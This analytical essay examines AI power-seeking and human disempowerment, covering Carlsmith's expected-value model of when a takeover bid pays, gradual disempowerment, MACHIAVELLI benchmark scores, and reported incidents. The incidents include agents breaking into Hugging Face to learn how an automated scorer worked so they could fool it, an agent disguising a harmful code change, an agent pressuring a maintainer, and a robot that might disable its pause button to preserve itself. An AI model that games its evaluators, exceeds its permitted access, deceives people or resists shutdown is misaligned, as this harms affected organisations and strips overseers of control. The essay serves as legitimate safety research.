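The case for expecting AI systems to dominate people is clearest if force is the best way to get people's labour or prevent their interference. Bales doubts that force would always be best. A country can get the products of another's labour by conquering it, but war is expensive even for the winner, and the aggressor may lose. Trade often gets the same goods more cheaply, and it may make the other side less dangerous because a war would interrupt business both sides value.

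If an AI system attacked people, they would probably fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If no single system were far ahead of the rest, people might also find allies among the others. Both possibilities make force riskier and trade more attractive. The system would also gain less from force if it and people depended on each other, or if each could do things the other couldn't.

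It is less clear whether people would be safer with one advanced AI system or with many. Bales cites research by Martin and colleagues, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many other countries can make it more likely, because the two then depend less on each other. He infers that trade between people and AI might do most to prevent conflict if there were only one advanced system. But people would then have no other AI systems to ally with against it.

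AI systems that trade with people could still dominate them. Critics have accused both the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to gain power over poorer countries. If an AI-run company were the only employer in a region, it could decide how people there live without hurting anybody. Bales thinks trade complicates the argument that AI would disempower people, because one would have to explain how the economic relationship would come to harm them.

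### How far a goal reaches

In each of these cases, the size of the loss depends heavily on what Bales calls the scope of a system's goals. For a stock-trading system, a narrow goal would be to give good advice, within the next minute, about one trade. A broad goal would be to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Controlling civilisation would not help the system give that advice, but it would greatly help it make money without limit.

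Carlsmith makes the same point about time. A system that has ten minutes to finish a piece of code might be able to use stolen computing power, but it may not have time to steal it. He sees no strong commercial case for systems that plan over an unlimited future, but some useful tasks last for years, such as managing a pension or helping a company grow. Training could also produce long-term goals that nobody intended. For instance, a system trained to be harmless might develop the goal of minimizing harm in the distant future.

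Narrow goals would greatly reduce the risk of severe loss but would not remove it. Bales imagines a group of AI systems that could seize control very easily. They might agree to do so together and use that control to achieve each member's goal, because this could be the easiest method even when the goals are small. He notes that this relies on strong assumptions about how powerful the systems are and how well they coordinate. He regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broad goals.

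### When a bid for control pays

Even if a system's goals reach far enough to make control of the world worth having, it has to compare an attempt to gain control with the best it could do otherwise. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that people often leave this comparison too vague when they appeal to instrumental convergence, and that he did so himself in some of his earlier work. He now separates the chance of success from four attitudes that a system might have:

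- **Satisfaction:** how good its best option is if it makes no bid for power.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would have after succeeding.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. The money would be useful to her, so the claim that wealth helps with most goals is true for her. She may still decide against the theft because she likes her job, objects to stealing or is afraid of prison.

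One can put numbers on this. Let *C* be the value that a system places on cooperating, *S* the value of a successful bid for control and *F* the value of a failed one. If *p* is the chance of success, the bid has a higher expected value than cooperation when

p·S + (1 − p)·F > C, which means that p > (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose an AI system values a successful bid for power at 1, a failed bid at 0, and cooperating with people at 0.6. The bid is then better than cooperating only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If people offer the system better terms of trade, raising the value of cooperation to 0.9, the chance must be above 90 percent. The system's other attitudes also change this threshold.

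| Situation | Cooperation | Success | Failure | Bid pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Trade improves | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| The system dislikes what it would have to do | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 75% |
| Failure is much worse | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 80% |
| Failure costs little | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Cooperation offers almost nothing | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 5% |

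The row in which failure has only minor consequences for the AI system may be the most worrying. If developers respond to a failed attempt by correcting the system slightly and putting it back to work, it has a reason to try even when it will probably fail. One commenter on the 2024 essay expects something close to the final row, because they think AI systems' values would hardly overlap with people's and people would therefore have little to offer them.

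Another commenter argues that an AI system could gain a lot by cooperating. A system that wanted paperclips could earn money lawfully and buy enormous numbers of them, without the losses of a war in which other AI systems might join the human side. He adds that a takeover might lose some of its advantage as it became easier, because a system that everyone knew would win could get most of what it wanted by negotiating. Even a small risk or expense would then be a reason not to fight. This seems right about violence, but if the system got 97 percent of everything by negotiating, people would have to live on the remaining 3 percent and could end up disenfranchised without a fight.

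These calculations assume that a system makes the choice only once. A system that expected to become more capable might cooperate now to try later, when its chances were better. Its good behaviour when it had a 50 percent chance of success would then be poor evidence of what it would do with a 95 percent chance.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk, in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, avoids most of these complications by assuming that a system could take over the world very easily and in many ways. The risk of failure would not deter such a system. If it had a rule against lying, it could choose a method that involved no lies, or none that it recognised as lies. Almost any preference for controlling the world would be enough to make it try. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from his theorems, which are most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute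 power.

Carlsmith illustrates how much depends on this assumption with Bostrom's example of a system that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has. Suppose the system is already 99.9 percent sure that its paperclip exists. If a takeover attempt had even a 1 percent chance of failing and leading people to destroy the paperclip, the system would do better not to try.

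Even an AI system that was certain to succeed in a takeover might not want the result. Carlsmith points out that someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom might not want it if they could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. A system could also have other goals that a takeover would interfere with. He imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family, but who would have to leave for a month to conquer the world. That person would probably stay home and accept being slightly less sure of making the paperclip.

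Under this framework, developers can make an AI system safer by changing what it wants, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or what it is able to do, which he calls option control. Societies prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Neither method has to be perfect if together they make cooperation the better choice for the system. A fairly crude dislike of deception, for example, might be enough to stop a system that could succeed only by deceiving people.

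Carlsmith is moderately hopeful that people can avoid building a single AI system able to take over on its own. This depends on other powerful AI systems keeping such a system in check, but they could cooperate with it or independently stop obeying people. He therefore expects the default path to lead to what he calls global vulnerability, in which people stay in power only because AI systems choose not to take over or because active efforts to restrict them succeed.

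### Unfamiliar kinds of power

These calculations assume that AI systems would recognise the same opportunities for power as people do. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) challenges this assumption, arguing that AGIs may have world models (internal representations of how the world works) that are very different from ours. If so, it is unclear whether they would seek money, political influence or any other familiar kind of power. According to the paper, they could still be dangerous, because they might discover kinds of power that people have not thought of and would not know to guard against.

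The objection is most convincing for systems that learn about the world without much help from people. But many current systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers want them to do human jobs, which would be difficult without some understanding of money and authority. The models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment readily inferred that knowledge of an affair could give them leverage over an executive.

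An AI's world model affects some routes to disempowerment more than others. To exploit people's labour or guard against their interference, a system must represent them as workers or opponents. A system with no concept of a person could not do either, but it could still use up the water they drink. A world model very different from ours might therefore make domination less likely but do little to prevent incapacitation, and it might make the harm harder for people to foresee.

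### Losing influence without a power-seeker

In the arguments so far, the danger comes from AI systems that pursue their own goals. Bales also mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that people will use AI in so many areas that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or direct. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops an argument of this kind, in which people lose their influence over society even though no AI system tries to take it.

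"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's labour and thought. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to help its citizens earn, and a general needs soldiers willing to obey. As AI systems replace human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from drones could neglect its citizens without suffering for it.

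Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. Companies that have replaced their workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that make replacement easier, and AI-generated media could make those laws seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Their argument depends on AI systems gaining power-to, in the form of an ability to do what people now do, and on people continuing to find them worth using. It does not rely on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

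Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people control a smaller share of the economy, even if their income grows. Suppose people receive 60 percent of the income in an economy of size 100, and AI systems then make the economy ten times larger while people's share falls to 12 percent. Their income doubles, from 60 to 120. They might welcome the extra income, but they could still struggle to buy land, because its supply has not grown and they would have to bid against owners with far more money. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, even though the economy is extremely productive.

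*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how the absolute version could happen. AI becomes capable enough for wide use, people lose the jobs that supported them, and they can no longer afford to survive. The paper classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, so there is no single system for engineers to correct. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come later in the process, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also stresses people's growing dependence on AI, and links this to a 2019 essay in which Paul Christiano described humanity "going out with a whimper".

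80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes that preventing power-seeking would therefore not be enough for safety. Bales calls the absolute version incapacitation. Disenfranchisement is harder to establish, because a small group of people might own the AI systems and keep making the important decisions. Nearly everyone would then have lost their influence, but humanity, in Bales's sense, would not have. Humanity would lose its influence too only if the owners and officials also handed over their decisions, perhaps because competitors who let AI systems decide were doing better.

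Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing a public that hardly reacts. He argues that people who see their position deteriorating would organise against it, but that in both accounts feedback only makes the danger worse. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules about the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

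Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less than he needs. As he acknowledges, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, as the studios needed the screenwriters. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that AI will remove this source of influence. If a studio could produce equally popular films without writers, it could wait out a strike indefinitely. Jedlička also notes that they expect AI-enhanced security forces to keep any revolution in check. A government with such forces would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

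Resistance could still succeed if it came early, while employers and governments still depended on people. Jedlička thinks it might come early, because people respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people's expectation of very advanced AI might cause before that AI exists. Such a break might prevent gradual disempowerment, but it might not be peaceful. He imagines open conflict between a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and those whom AI has pushed aside.

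His other objection is that the gradual scenarios assume events would unfold in much the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. If some of these societies kept people in important roles, humanity's loss of influence would not be global and might not be permanent. Whether they could keep doing so would depend on how much it weakened them. A country that insisted on human judges and managers might do well despite being a little poorer than its neighbours, but one that insisted on human generals might be unable to defend itself.

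## Which kinds of power AI systems have shown in tests and incidents

Most of the ways AI systems might disempower people require systems more capable than today's. Existing systems still provide some evidence, because researchers have tested what they do when power would help them, and a few have sought power without permission. There was less evidence in 2023, when Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong conceptual arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power but no public example of a misaligned system doing so. Some of her evidence concerned what language models write about themselves, not what they do. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to express a desire for power and for avoiding shutdown.

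### Scoring power in text games

In 2023 Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures, among other things, how much power an AI agent gathers while it pursues a goal. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the agent reads a passage and picks one of several actions, and it earns points for reaching the game's goals. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, who reused the benchmark, explain that it treats power as the ability to influence the state of the world and scores four sources of it:

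- physical energy, in watts
- money
- influence on the well-being of other characters
- social influence, meaning effects on the social status of the agent or of others

The benchmark adds up all four scores from every scene in a playthrough, then averages these sums over several playthroughs.

Energy and money are resources for power-to. Influence on well-being is close to Goldman's notion of power over someone's welfare. Social influence is closest to power-over, but a character can rise in status without getting anyone to do anything. A character who builds a windmill and one who ruins a rival could therefore end up with the same total, so the total alone doesn't show whether a character has gained control over people.

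Mujtaba and colleagues tested several agents on ten of the games. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and an agent that chooses at random gets a power score of 100.

| Agent | Points | Physical | Money | Well-being | Social | All power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 30 | 173 | 151 | 164 | 167 | 164 |
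| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 28 | 109 | 113 | 104 | 102 | 106 |
| Small language model | 13 | 100 | 103 | 101 | 99 | 101 |

The agent trained only for points gained more power of every kind, in roughly similar proportions, so there is no sign that it favoured control over people above money or strength. Some of the increase, though probably not all of it, could come from how the benchmark adds up scores, because an agent that keeps its character alive longer has more scenes in which to gain power. The "artificial conscience" is a model that penalised actions during training if it predicted that they were immoral, harmful or power-seeking. The agent trained with it kept almost 90 percent of the first agent's points lead over random play but gained only about a tenth of the extra power, so most of that power was apparently unnecessary for winning points.

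The language model's low scores are weaker evidence of restraint, because it may just have been bad at the games. It was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and it barely outscored random play. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that in Pan and colleagues' original tests, the much more capable GPT-4 showed a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and achieving its goals.

When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from particular kinds of behaviour, power-seeking tended to rise and fall with killing, stealing and physical harm, while deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction. They suggest this is because the games often offer a mild wrong as the alternative to a violent one, so an agent that avoids killing will lie instead. One could also read the pattern as evidence that the agents gained power by getting rid of people and not by controlling them. Mujtaba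 and colleagues chose the ten games, which include *Battlemage* and *Undercover Agent*, for their wide range of unethical options, so the games are not a typical sample of the tasks people give to AI systems.

Tests published in 2025 used different criteria for power-seeking. Mujtaba and colleagues kept MACHIAVELLI's labels and trained classifiers to predict them from the text of each choice. Anthropic's blackmail experiment counted attempts to coerce one man, and Yang and colleagues' simulations counted the options a bystander lost, regardless of the assistant's goal. An agent that got rich by inventing a better water pump would appear power-seeking on MACHIAVELLI's money score, but it would pass Anthropic's test, and by Yang and colleagues' measure it might even have empowered the people around it.

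### Breaking in to learn how a test works

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether each of its agents could break into practice software using one specified flaw. It meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For the investigation, METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

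Many of the agents had exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

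The agents sought access to computers, private records and code, which is power-to. They wanted it for a task and had little need for people. They asked for access to some private datasets, and a few of them got it. If a person approved the request, that was power-over in Dahl's broad sense, which covers every successful request. In a more worrying case, an agent used stolen access to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. If an employee had relied on the description, the agent would have gained power-over by deceiving them. However, when agents reasoned about falsifying the records of their own work, METR always found them trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

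Hugging Face still lost exclusive control of part of its systems, and the agents shared private records and code with one another. As with the farmers whose river an AI-run company diverts, the harm didn't depend on anyone obeying an order. The incident is also a small, real example of a gain in power-to that meant a loss for other people, because only one party can decide who reads a private file.

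The incident supports the claim that capable agents will pursue power as a means, which had previously rested mostly on theory and games. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". A reader of the post suggested an explanation that amounts to instrumental convergence: the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that. The incident also makes narrow goals less reassuring, since passing a single exercise is a very narrow goal. In terms of Carlsmith's comparison, an agent with an impossible exercise expected to gain almost nothing by following the rules, so breaking them could look worthwhile even with a poor chance of success.

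The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want control over people, or that they would pursue power until humanity had none. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. The period it studied also ended on July 13, before agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. Those later events might be better evidence about conflict with people, because an agent that controls its developer's computers may be able to obstruct people trying to stop it.

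METR's judgement about motives relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning and on AI analysis of it. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and left most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the attackers ran the same model, and the rest ran a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. METR noticed that the agents doing the analysis often sided with the agent they were reading about, and warns that this may have made the attackers' reasoning and deception look better than they were.

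### Agents with power over other agents

In the Hugging Face case, the clearest attempts at control were aimed at other AI agents. One agent with a large budget took charge of much of the work on fooling the scorer and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. One recruiter argued to such an agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others.

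It is hard to say how much power this gave the coordinator, for the reason Dahl gave about senators. Many agents were already working on the projects it assigned them, so some would have done the work anyway. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents, which might explain why they were so willing. *M* could be high for an agent that wrecked its own run when the coordinator asked, and close to zero for one that was only told to continue what it was doing.

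The agents also developed rules about who could decide what. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a file that belonged to an absent colleague. It looked up how others had handled such absences, announced a countdown, and went ahead only when nobody objected. The colleague later thanked it. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and treated their silence as consent. Every agent formally had a veto, but hardly any could have read the message in time. This resembles the form of power Bachrach and Baratz described, in which someone keeps an issue from ever coming up for debate.

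Because power-over concerns people, an agent's control over other agents looks more like power-to. It lets the coordinator achieve things it couldn't do alone. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. A developer who tested each agent separately could therefore underestimate what a thousand of them can do.

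The recruits' behaviour fits badly with Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of goals, because an agent that wants above all to pass its exercise should not volunteer to fail it. Their behaviour makes more sense if they cared to some extent about one another's success, and METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Bostrom's argument allows for this, since an agent has no reason to preserve itself if its goal is just as likely to be achieved without it. But one agent planned an experiment on the scorer and then removed the experiment minutes before it finished. It had reasoned that the experiment had perhaps a 20 percent chance or more of spoiling its own result and less than a 5 percent chance of being useful.

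### A maintainer who refused

In a smaller case, an AI agent pressured a software maintainer, who refused. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the incident in August 2026 among 19 unsanctioned actions that agents had taken across 10 of 122 runs.

Trying to change what the maintainer did was an attempt at power-over, and it failed. But a count of unsanctioned actions has the same drawback as MACHIAVELLI's total, because it gives equal weight to an agent opening a file it should have left alone and an agent pressuring a person. A developer can use the count to learn how often agents break their limits, but not whether they are becoming more inclined to control people.

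The refusal also doesn't show that the agent had no power over the maintainer. If its pressure had raised the chance of his agreeing from 10 percent to 60 percent, *M* would be 0.5, and he would still refuse four times in ten. The persuasion studies could estimate such effects because they randomly assigned thousands of people to conversations. A single incident can show that an agent tried to pressure someone and whether it succeeded, but very little about how it would do with the next maintainer.

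### Measuring what people can still do

MACHIAVELLI scores what an agent gains, and the incident reports describe what agents did. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose measuring what people are left able to do. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, they suggest that an AI system should estimate, for every goal a person might have, how likely she would be to achieve it. The estimate takes into account her habits and mistakes, what other people will do and what the system itself will do. Her power, in bits, is then

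W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)²

Here V(g) is her chance of achieving goal *g*, and the sum runs over all the goals she might have. The system doesn't need information about which of them she actually has. The result measures human power-to, much as Turner and colleagues' formula measures an agent's.

Someone who can bring about any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The measure favours reliability because it squares the chance of achieving each goal. Four goals that she can achieve for certain give her 2 bits, but four goals with a 50% chance each give X = 4 × (½)² = 1, which is 0 bits. Power can be negative when chance decides nearly everything.

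To combine people's power, the system adds up 1/X for each person and acts to keep the total low, both now and later. This protects the people who have the least power. If two people have two certain options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses an option, her term alone rises to 1, so the total stays above 1 however much the other person gains.

Ana and Ben's office light shows what difference this makes, if the metric counts "on" and "off" as their two possible goals.

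| Arrangement | Ana's power (bits) | Ben's power (bits) | Total of 1/X (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty timer sets the light at random | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Ana controls the switch | 1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| They toss a coin each morning for the switch | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.78 |
| Each has a separate lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The metric still gives no reason to prefer Ana to Ben, but it ranks tossing a coin above giving either of them the switch permanently.

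Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world in which a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where she wanted to go. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the system would treat people whose interests conflict.

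*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham 2026) derives a similar metric from a list of axioms and works out what it implies in simple cases. One result answers Gallow's complaint that a longer menu takes longer to read. Suppose a diner is ten times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any particular other dish. With three dishes on the menu, she gets the right one 83 percent of the time and has 1.06 bits of power. With nine dishes, she gets it only 56 percent of the time, but the greater variety raises her power to 1.47 bits. With thirty dishes, she gets it 26 percent of the time and her power falls to 0.98 bits, so a system that followed the metric would offer her nine.

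In another case, the person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the system does best by asking her to confirm each order once. Without a confirmation, it acts on too many wrong orders. The delay from asking a second time would outweigh the benefit, because the metric, like the 2025 version, gives less weight to goals that take longer to achieve.

### Where the metric goes wrong

Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham predict looks like the power-seeking that the metric is meant to prevent. A robot that estimates that people need its help has a reason to protect itself. In their analysis, it would usually leave people a pause button but disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. If it estimated that it was useful enough, it might disable the pause button too. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off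 so that it can keep playing chess, this robot would resist in order to help the people trying to switch it off. If it were wrong about its usefulness, they would have lost the means of correcting the mistake.

The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them cooperate less well. And it might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this last effect is a problem if people's own power keeps growing. The distinction between power-to and domination supports them, because a growing gap does not by itself take anything away from anyone. But the metric would be a poor guide to whether the gap had become dangerous, because it relies on the system's prediction of its own conduct. People at the mercy of a system that predicted it would treat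 them well would score as highly as people it could not harm. Pettit would say that the metric overlooks domination altogether.

The metric also misses much preference shaping. Its list of possible goals stays the same whatever the person currently wants, so the system gains nothing by persuading her to want things that are easy to provide. But the metric also records no loss if somebody changes her goals and leaves her equally able to achieve all the others. It would register false beliefs only if they made her less able to get what she might want. Heitzig and Potham add that they have not studied people's influence over one another's power, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. They worry especially that a system might adopt a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave.

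In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' new access would not have changed the metric by itself, and neither would the coordinator's control over its recruits, because the metric counts only human power. It would have recorded the losses of people whose private data the agents read, but the size of those losses would depend on how one lists the goals. Suppose that a data owner could achieve any of 1,000 separate goals, and that keeping her records private was one of them. The breach would remove that goal and lower her measured power by about 0.0014 bits. If each goal instead combines one of 1,000 other aims with a choice about whether the records stay private, the same breach would remove half of her 2,000 combinations and lower her measured power by a full bit.

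Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on July 13, so its loss of control over its servers was temporary, but nobody can undo the agents' discovery of a secret. The long-term version of the metric would give the permanent loss more weight. It would have recorded almost no loss for the maintainer, since he refused and kept his options. That fairly describes the harm to him but misses that the agent had sought power over a person and might do so again. The long-term version could in principle have given a warning before either incident, but only if the system's model of the world had predicted that agents would exceed their limits in these ways.
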